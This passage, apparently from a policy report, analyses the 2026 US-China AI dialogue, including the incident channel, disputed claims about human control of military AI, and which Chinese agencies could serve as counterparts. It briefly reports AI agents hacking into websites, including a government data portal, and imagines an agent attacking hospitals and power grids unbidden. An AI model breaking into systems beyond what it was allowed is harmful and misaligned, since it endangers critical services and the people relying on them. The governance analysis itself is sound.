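
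### The first session in New York

He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on Sunday, September 20. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) put AI in its headline but gave it only one short sentence, after three paragraphs on trade. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for reporting AI incidents. He called the talks a success, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

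Four days later a MOFCOM spokesman described the session as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". He also said the two sides had reached several points of consensus, and listed tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council among the subjects discussed. In a separate sentence afterwards, which Global Times reproduced, he claimed only that the AI dialogue had taken place.

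The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) used a different name on September 28, when Guo said that China was willing to stay in touch with the United States through "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The two descriptions are compatible, since a dialogue between governments can take place within trade talks. But China had also used "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" for the Geneva talks. If the 2026 talks continue that series, the MFA has some claim to them because it led the earlier talks. If they are a branch of the trade talks, as MOFCOM's count suggests, they belong to He Lifeng's team.

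Guo may simply have been using a familiar phrase, and there is no public sign of a quarrel between the two ministries. He was also answering a different question, about whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. He gave the MFA's usual answer that the UN should remain the main channel.

Both governments published a list of the agencies that attended the Geneva talks. The Chinese accounts of the New York session name the Chinese delegation's leader, He Lifeng, but no agencies. It is therefore unclear from these accounts whether the NDRC, the CAC or the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) sent anyone, or what expertise the delegation had.

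### What the presidents agreed on in Washington

Xi and Trump met at the White House on September 24. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, which was probably a mild complaint about export controls. He proposed that they continue the dialogue, discuss AI's risks and benefits, and work together against its misuse. He added that people had to keep control of the technology. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

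Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng, the senior leaders responsible for the internet regulator (the CAC), diplomacy and the trade talks respectively, all attended and heard Xi endorse the dialogue. Cai's presence is weak evidence about the CAC's role, however, because he is also Xi's chief of staff and would probably have been there anyway.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit came out late the following night, and China announced its version of the results on September 26. The two governments agreed on more than they had after Woodside or Geneva. Both reported a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting in or by November.

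The American and Chinese accounts differed on what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or "SI", the term Trump prefers, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also reported that both leaders had accepted the term. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence". When the agency reported on the Shenzhen summit two months later, it used the Chinese term for "super intelligence" once, in its summary of Trump's remarks, and the ordinary term for AI in its summary of Xi's.

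The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American documents is the same as China's AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name does not mean that China agreed to discuss machines beyond human ability.

### The incident channel

The channel was the most practical result of the September talks. Bessent said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz points out, however, that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel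 or what would happen after an alert.

An example shows why these details matter. Suppose that an AI agent built by a Chinese company broke into computers in the United States without anyone having ordered it to. For a warning to reach Washington in time:

1. The company would have to notice and tell a Chinese authority.
2. That authority would have to judge the incident serious enough to report abroad.
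3. An official with permission to do so would have to send the message.
4. An American official would have to believe it and pass it to people who could act.

The channel covers only the last two steps. The first step depends on China's domestic rules and on how willing a company is to admit a failure. The second depends on people who can tell a serious incident from an ordinary fault.

A warning would be valuable mainly because an accident of this kind could look like an attack. Bessent has said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". To give a warning, the government with the faulty model would have to admit that the model was its own, possibly while the other side was still looking for a culprit. It would be easier for a government that noticed a suspicious event to use the channel to ask whether the other knew about it.

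Several Chinese bodies could plausibly staff the channel. The MFA has experience delivering delicate messages at short notice. CNCERT, the emergency center under the CAC, handles cybersecurity incidents and would be better able to understand what had happened. He Lifeng's trade team negotiated the channel but does not usually handle emergencies. A diplomat could also take the calls while CNCERT supplied the facts, if the MFA and CNCERT had agreed on this in advance.

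The channel was probably easier to agree on than rules for AI models, because a promise to send warnings does not require either country to limit any model. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The Shenzhen summit

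In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to compare how each tests its most advanced models ahead of a release, and how people can keep "human judgment firmly in command". This agenda was much more technical than the protocol he had described in May, but it was what the Americans expected to discuss, not something China had promised.

The chip dispute worsened in the following days. On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the US Treasury, Bessent's department, had helped draft the new restrictions. The Treasury and MOFCOM, the two institutions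 most visible in the AI dialogue, were thus on opposite sides of the chip dispute in the week of the summit.

Xi and Trump met on November 19, during a gathering of Asian and Pacific leaders. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the Chinese readout, AI takes up one sentence of Xi's remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, migration and telephone fraud. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The English version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), uses "security risks", though *anquan* could equally be translated as "safety".

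The sentence is a little more pointed than Xi's remarks in September, when he spoke of AI's benefits as well as its risks and emphasized misuse. In Shenzhen he mentioned only risks and human control. One sentence in a summary is not enough to establish a change of policy, but it does show that Xi was willing to raise the subject during a dispute over chips, as he had been in Lima. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but it is unclear from the readout whether the plan will cover AI.

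Trump's own statements are hard to reconcile. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*). The next day, at the White House, he said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Yet in Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his approach with Xi's call for human control.

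The statements may not contradict each other, since Trump could accept an understanding with China while rejecting rules that bind many countries. But an agreement to write common rules would have been the year's largest result, and the Chinese readout contains only "communication and coordination".

### Bessent's claim about military decisions

On November 20, Bessent told the business channel CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He listed this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

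If China accepted this, it went well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. How far beyond is unclear, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. Firing an automatic air defense system at an incoming missile is a military decision, so the first version would require a person to take part. The second probably would not, because few people would call one shot a major action.

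Only the American side has described the agreement. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement released after the talks includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that, at the end of November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Bessent is a well-placed witness because he was at Trump's side when the meeting began. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with his account, but also with a much vaguer conversation. China had used similar general language for three years, during which it declined to endorse the 2024 military AI blueprint. Xi commands the armed forces and could have made the promise himself, but the United States would find it hard to invoke a promise that appears in no Chinese text.

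Even a written version of Bessent's wording might not ensure that officers exercise much judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an adversary. He said commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on its recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved" in the decision, as Bessent's wording requires.

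### The two sides' accounts

The table sets out what each side said about the main subjects in 2026.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue, May | A protocol to keep AI models from nonstate actors | Promoting AI's development and improving its governance |
| Next meeting, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, by November | AI dialogue on risks and benefits, in November |
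| Incidents, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Testing, November | Comparing best practices for tests before release | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
| Human control, November | "Human judgment firmly in command" | AI must always remain under human control |
| Military decisions, November | Humans always involved | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
| Common rules, November | Trump: agreed to write safety rules together | Communication and coordination to prevent risks |

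The dialogue and the incident channel are the most certain results, because both governments announced them in writing. The claims about military decisions and common rules come from what Bessent and Trump told reporters after Shenzhen. No joint text requires model testing, defines an incident, limits what a model may do, sets a rule for military AI or provides a way to check compliance.

The two accounts agree most closely on human control. Bessent and Xi both applied the principle to AI in general, but only Bessent extended it to military decisions, and Xi paired it with *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

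### The round scheduled for November 27 and the agencies that would suit it

The next round of the dialogue was scheduled for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The two teams had prepared for it within the trade consultation mechanism, discussing the agenda, participants and topics several times, online and in person.

The main point of Sheehan's guide is that the right participants depend on the topics. He assumes that each country sends a delegation drawn from several bodies, with one or two in the lead, and matches each subject with the Chinese body best able to discuss it. The last column compares his list with public accounts of the 2026 talks.

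| Subject | Best Chinese counterpart, according to Sheehan | Did it come up in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and standards for advanced models | The CAC and the bodies under it | Yes, in Bessent's speech |
| AI policy as a whole, including development | The NDRC | Yes, as "risks and benefits" |
| Where AI science is heading and its long-term effects | MOST | Indirectly, through human control |
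| Practical uses of AI and industry standards | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | No |
| International governance | The MFA and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Mainly from China, which prefers the UN |

Sheehan expects the NDRC to lead the delegation under He Lifeng, because it coordinates the ministries and has strong ties to him. The other likely leader is the MFA's Department of Arms Control, which Sheehan would consider an improvement on the regional department that led in Geneva. The CAC could run a working group on testing but is unlikely to lead the whole delegation, since it mainly handles domestic matters and political content. Sheehan would also welcome more Party commissions in the talks, because they hold more power than the ministries.

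Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of the rivalries among Chinese agencies, that parts of his guide are informed speculation, and that the United States cannot simply choose its partners. The talks have since expanded beyond his list. He does not assign the incident channel to anyone, and none of the bodies he recommends could speak for the armed forces about military decisions.

He would begin with how to test models for threats that cross borders and endanger both countries. He thinks the most important measures will be domestic for now, and he does not expect a bargain in which one side acts because the other has promised to. But he thinks the talks can help each government learn from the other's methods. Such an exchange would not require China to accept any new obligation, but the people who design and run China's tests would have to attend.

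Three days before the scheduled date, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed a more demanding subject in the Chinese business publication *Caixin*, namely what developers must do before they release a system. Two governments can compare tests while leaving companies free to ignore the results. If they discuss what companies must do, they also have to consider who checks the results and who can stop a release. In China, that discussion would turn to the CAC, which must already approve public chatbots.

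## Whether divided authority limits what China can agree to

He Lifeng leads China's AI talks with the United States, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which answers to a different leader, is responsible for the model tests that Bessent wants to compare. Similar divisions of authority have appeared in China's AI diplomacy since 2023, and they can be interpreted in three ways. They may leave foreign governments without a partner who has both expertise and power. They may matter little, because the leadership can resolve them whenever it chooses. Or they may be useful to China, which can send different people to different forums.

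### The missing partner

Sheehan comes closest to arguing that foreigners lack a suitable partner, since he sees a tension in China between holding power and being able to engage with Americans. He notes, though, that the CAC dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when those companies still hoped to enter the Chinese market. He still thinks the two governments can have a productive dialogue if they approach it well.

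Qiao-Franco and van Beek give a reason to worry that a promise made abroad could be weakened when China carries it out. Ministries turn the leadership's broad goals into rules, often without direct input from the State Council or the Politburo Standing Committee. Local governments then interpret those rules, and companies in special pilot zones may bypass some of them. Suppose He Lifeng promised that Chinese developers would test their models for hacking abilities. The CAC would probably decide which models to cover and what counts as passing, and a province might apply the rules leniently to a local company. However, Qiao-Franco and van Beek also find that one ministry usually leads in each area and that ministries sign one another's rules to secure support, so the system is less chaotic than it looks from a list of agencies.

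Scholars use "fragmentation" in different senses. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, cite earlier work by Roberts and colleagues, who applied the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to the balance between central agencies and local governments. A foreign negotiator is more likely to worry about rivalry between ministries. Chen and Xu studied how China protects minors online and regulates content, and found that companies and social groups help produce the rules. If the same is true of rules for advanced models, foreigners would have to look outside the state for some of the expertise they need, whichever ministry they deal with.

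The main weakness of this argument is that no published account describes an AI commitment that China's leaders wanted to accept but could not because their agencies disagreed. Slow clearance in Beijing might explain why China did not join the two Seoul texts in 2024, but so might objections to their content.

### What the leadership can settle

Divided authority may hardly matter, because the leadership can settle any dispute. None of the main analysts of China's AI policy argues this outright, but some evidence supports it. Lieberthal found that power above the ministries was extraordinarily concentrated, and seven agencies agreed on the generative AI rules within three months once the leadership had made its wishes known. In Lima, Xi accepted a sentence on nuclear weapons without a second meeting of the Geneva delegations.

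Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, also suggests that the agencies carry out what the leaders decide. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he says the presidents have reached consensus on a range of issues and their working teams should now communicate more to put it into practice.

Leaders have limited time, and before they can settle a dispute they have to hear about it, understand it and think it worth settling. Qiao-Franco and van Beek conclude that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the specifics of AI policy. Xi can affirm on his own that AI must remain under human control, but an agreement on testing would raise many smaller questions, such as which models to test, who sees the results and what happens after a failure. The Standing Committee could not take up each of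 these. It could authorize one official to decide them, but neither government has said how much discretion He Lifeng has on AI.

The argument is therefore strongest for short political commitments and weakest for technical agreements, which need many decisions from people who understand the subject.

### A different representative for each forum

No one clearly argues that China gains by changing its representative either, though Sheehan's account of the Paris summit lends the idea some support. He notes that Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who went to Paris, oversees the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and that the choice may reflect the summit's change of emphasis. Changing representatives could let China send someone who knows the subject and who can truthfully say that an awkward request belongs to another ministry.

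The table lists the main official meetings at which someone other than Xi led the Chinese side. It leaves out speeches, such as Ding Xuexiang's at Davos, and China's own conferences.

| Date | Meeting | Main subject | Who led for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | Safety of advanced models | Wu Zhaohui, Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) |
| May 2024 | Talks with the United States, Geneva | AI risk | Yang Tao, Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), North American department |
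| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety of advanced models | Not clear from public accounts |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | Help for developing countries | Fu Cong, MFA |
| September 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | Military AI | Ma Shengkun, MFA, arms control department |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Development and adoption | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier |
| May 2025 | Dialogue with Britain, Beijing | AI policy in general | Sun Xiaobo, MFA, arms control department |
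| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Development and its effects | Chen Jiachang, MOST |
| May 2026 | UN group on capacity-building, New York | Help for developing countries | Fu Cong, MFA, and Chen Jiachang, MOST |
| June 2026 | UN exchanges on military AI | Military AI | Shen Jian, MFA |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | International governance | Li Lecheng, MIIT |
| September 2026 | Talks with the United States, New York | AI, within trade talks | He Lifeng, vice premier |

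Some of China's choices of representative suit the subject well. It sent arms control diplomats to discuss military AI, and its chief trade negotiator led when AI came up during trade talks. Others are harder to explain. The minister of industry led the delegation to the UN Global Dialogue, even though it was about international governance, for which Sheehan considers the MFA the best counterpart.

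Other governments also influenced some of these choices. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them to Bletchley at the last minute, whereas France invited China early and at the level of a national leader. That could explain much of the difference in rank between Wu and Zhang. In 2026, the United States put the Treasury in charge, which made He Lifeng the obvious counterpart. The table is therefore better evidence that China adapts to each invitation than that it follows a plan.

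Changing representatives also makes negotiation harder. Of the people named in the table, only Fu and Chen appear more than once, so foreign officials often have to start again with someone new. This matters mainly when a negotiator has to remember why the other side rejected a particular test two years earlier. It matters little when China repeats a familiar position, because its delegations share the same texts.

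### Five candidates and the four tasks

A full counterpart would have to speak for the state, judge technical questions, get decisions from the leadership, and make agencies and companies comply. Here is how the main candidates compare.

| Candidate | Speaks for the state | Judges technical questions | Gets decisions from the top | Secures compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Yes | Little known capacity to test models | Through Wang Yi | No power over domestic ministries |
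| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Rarely leads abroad | Stronger on computing and economics than on model risk | Through He Lifeng, Ding Xuexiang and Li Qiang | Can press and fund others, but apparently not overrule the CAC |
| CAC | Has not led a major delegation on AI | Yes, with TC260 and CNCERT | Through Cai Qi | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Only in exchanges with foreign institutes | Yes, through its members | Indirectly, reportedly through the NDRC | None |
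| He Lifeng's office | Yes, in talks with the United States | No known AI specialists | He sits on the Politburo and works under Xi | Probably from the NDRC, not from the CAC |

The CAC has most of what a counterpart needs but lacks a mandate to negotiate. The leadership could give it one at any time, whereas the MFA would need years to build a testing staff. Even with a mandate, democracies would be uncomfortable working with the CAC because of its role in censorship.

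The CAC's power over developers is also limited in a way that is important for AI risk, because the 2023 rules for generative AI exclude internal use. If another country asked China to ensure that its laboratories tested powerful models before using them in-house, the CAC could not rely on those rules. A better-placed negotiator would not close this gap in the law.

He Lifeng's position is strong, but it depends on his role in the trade talks with the United States. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), in its account of the September talks, said he and Bessent would establish the AI dialogue in their capacity as the two sides' lead figures on trade. His mandate on AI could therefore weaken if the trade talks broke down.

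Together, the CAC and He Lifeng could cover all four tasks, with He negotiating and the CAC's specialists judging the tests and enforcing the result. But the arrangement would depend on Cai Qi or Xi.

### A hypothetical warning

An emergency would test this arrangement harder than a negotiation would. In one hypothetical case, American officials discover on a Saturday night that an AI agent is breaking into the networks of hospitals and power companies in the United States, and they see signs that it is attacking networks in China too. They do not know who launched it. They want to tell Beijing that it is not an American operation and ask for help in stopping it.

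OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

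In the hypothetical case, China would have to do four things:

1. Receive the warning. Bessent would probably try to reach He Lifeng, or the American embassy would call the MFA. The incident channel that the presidents agreed on in September was not yet working in mid-November, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. **Not publicly known:** who would answer at night or on a weekend.
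2. Judge the warning. CNCERT, the CAC's emergency center, could examine the attacks. It also has contacts with industry, since it helped launch an AI security committee in 2023 with Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and two leading laboratories. The police and the Ministry of State Security might hold other evidence, and the armed forces would presumably check their own networks. **Not publicly known:** which body would have the last word, and whether the others would share what they found.
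3. Approve a reply. Confirming the attack would reveal something about China's weak points, and saying that the agent was Chinese would be an admission. He Lifeng might want approval from Xi, and perhaps the views of Cai Qi and Wang Yi. **Not publicly known:** whether anyone below Xi may approve a reply, or whether officials have one prepared.
4. Act. The CAC could press a Chinese company to suspend the service, and the police could look for the person running it. If the agent used an open-source model on computers abroad, no Chinese body could simply switch it off. **Not publicly known:** whether one body could direct all the others in an AI emergency.

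The leadership could order every agency to cooperate once it understood the problem. The dangerous delay would come earlier, while the message passed from an official who could receive it to an engineer who could understand it. Procedures that give agencies months to agree on a regulation are too slow for software that can spread in minutes. Divided authority is therefore a greater handicap here than in drafting an agreement, but it is also easier to fix. A duty officer at CNCERT, a list of contacts and permission to send a first reply would remove much of the delay without changing the ministries.

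Distrust would be harder to remove. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, warns that governments may have little time or information to tell a malfunction from an attack. Xiao also describes how Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. A Chinese analyst might reasonably ask whether an American warning was an attempt to learn how China defends its networks.

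### The record of the military hotlines

The United States and China have used crisis telephones for many years, with discouraging results. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior official in Beijing. The two defense ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In August 2022, China canceled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

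On February 4, 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defense ministry later said that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

Fragmentation is a poor explanation for China's refusal to take the call. The armed forces have a single commander in Xi, and the Americans knew whom they wanted to reach. The Pentagon wanted to talk because relations were bad, but China's explanation suggests that its defense ministry saw a conversation as something the United States had to earn by behaving better. Even a single, powerful Chinese counterpart on AI could refuse to talk for the same reason.

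Concentrated power may even slow a response, because an official who fears punishment for saying the wrong thing has good reason to wait for instructions. That may have contributed to the silence in 2001.

The balloon case is only a partial guide to the hypothetical one. China was the accused party in 2023, whereas a country whose own hospitals were under attack would have an obvious reason to answer a call. The comparison is closer if Washington calls to say that a Chinese company's agent is attacking only American networks.

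Military contacts have improved since then. Officials from both sides met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Shanghai meeting went ahead even though the United States had tightened its chip restrictions two days earlier. That is encouraging, but a trade dispute tests these contacts much less than a collision or a cyberattack would.

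Regular meetings may help because officials are more likely to believe a warning from someone they know. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis happens.

### Is the United States more unified?

The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress has been slow amid differing views within the American administration, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited by The Korea Times. In this case, division in Washington seems to be delaying an agreement.

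The United States has also changed its lead agencies on AI. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led in Geneva in 2024, and the Treasury led in New York in 2026. When Sheehan wrote his guide to Chinese counterparts, he described the American roles other than Bessent's as "very much up in the air."

That author would find some familiar problems. The Treasury leads the talks but does not test models. The government's AI testing center is in the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip restrictions that China objects to. In November 2026, a Chinese official could have received three different messages from Washington within a week:

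- On November 10, Bessent said that he wanted a "constructive relationship" and an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times.
- On November 15, the State Department announced an agreement with nine partners to protect AI supply chains. A Chinese spokeswoman responded by criticizing closed and exclusive groups.
- On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on chips.

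This may have been deliberate. Bessent said in the same speech that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, so the administration may have decided to compete and talk at the same time. Chinese officials would still have had to work out which department's message counted most, as Americans must when MOFCOM and the MFA describe the same dialogue differently.

American departments have the advantage of answering to one president, who can overrule them quickly, but elections can replace the whole leadership. None of the officials who led the American delegation in Geneva led the talks in New York. The same four Chinese domestic agencies attended the Geneva talks and the dialogue with Britain a year later, so they may retain more knowledge from one round to the next, even when the head of the delegation changes.

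The more important difference for a negotiator may be how much outsiders can see of disputes within each government. American departments often argue through the press, so a Chinese diplomat can learn who opposes an agreement and why. Rivalries among Chinese agencies are mostly hidden, so an American who gets no answer often cannot tell whether the agencies disagree, the leaders have said no, or nobody has asked them.

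### What participants and scholars say the talks need

Xiao argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and safety specialists have much of the newest knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises. She thinks each government needs more expertise of its own and regular channels to outside specialists.

Her proposals do not require a single counterpart. She would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies on each side and later develop them into a formal crisis mechanism. A joint technical group would meet regularly to compare tests, incident reports and practices for releasing models. In the hypothetical case, these contacts would let CNCERT and an American agency exchange technical evidence directly while the political leaders decided what to say.

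Xiao considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising subject for early cooperation. The governments could identify types of critical infrastructure that need protection, or draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. She thinks the main obstacles are political, and advises against imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States imposed such measures three days before the Shenzhen summit. She also wants researchers to be able to meet online or in third countries without fearing that it will make later travel harder.

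She also criticizes Beijing. China has asked for substantive technical talks but, as of late August 2026, had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific goals, which left Washington to shape much of the discussion. Disagreement among the agencies could explain this, but a united government might also keep quiet to hear the other side's offer first.

Few specialists expect a large agreement soon. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, still thinks the talks are worth having. She said they let the United States see where Chinese AI is going and where it has failed, and that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities,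 "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it also gives China's security ministries a reason to keep their best engineers out of the talks.
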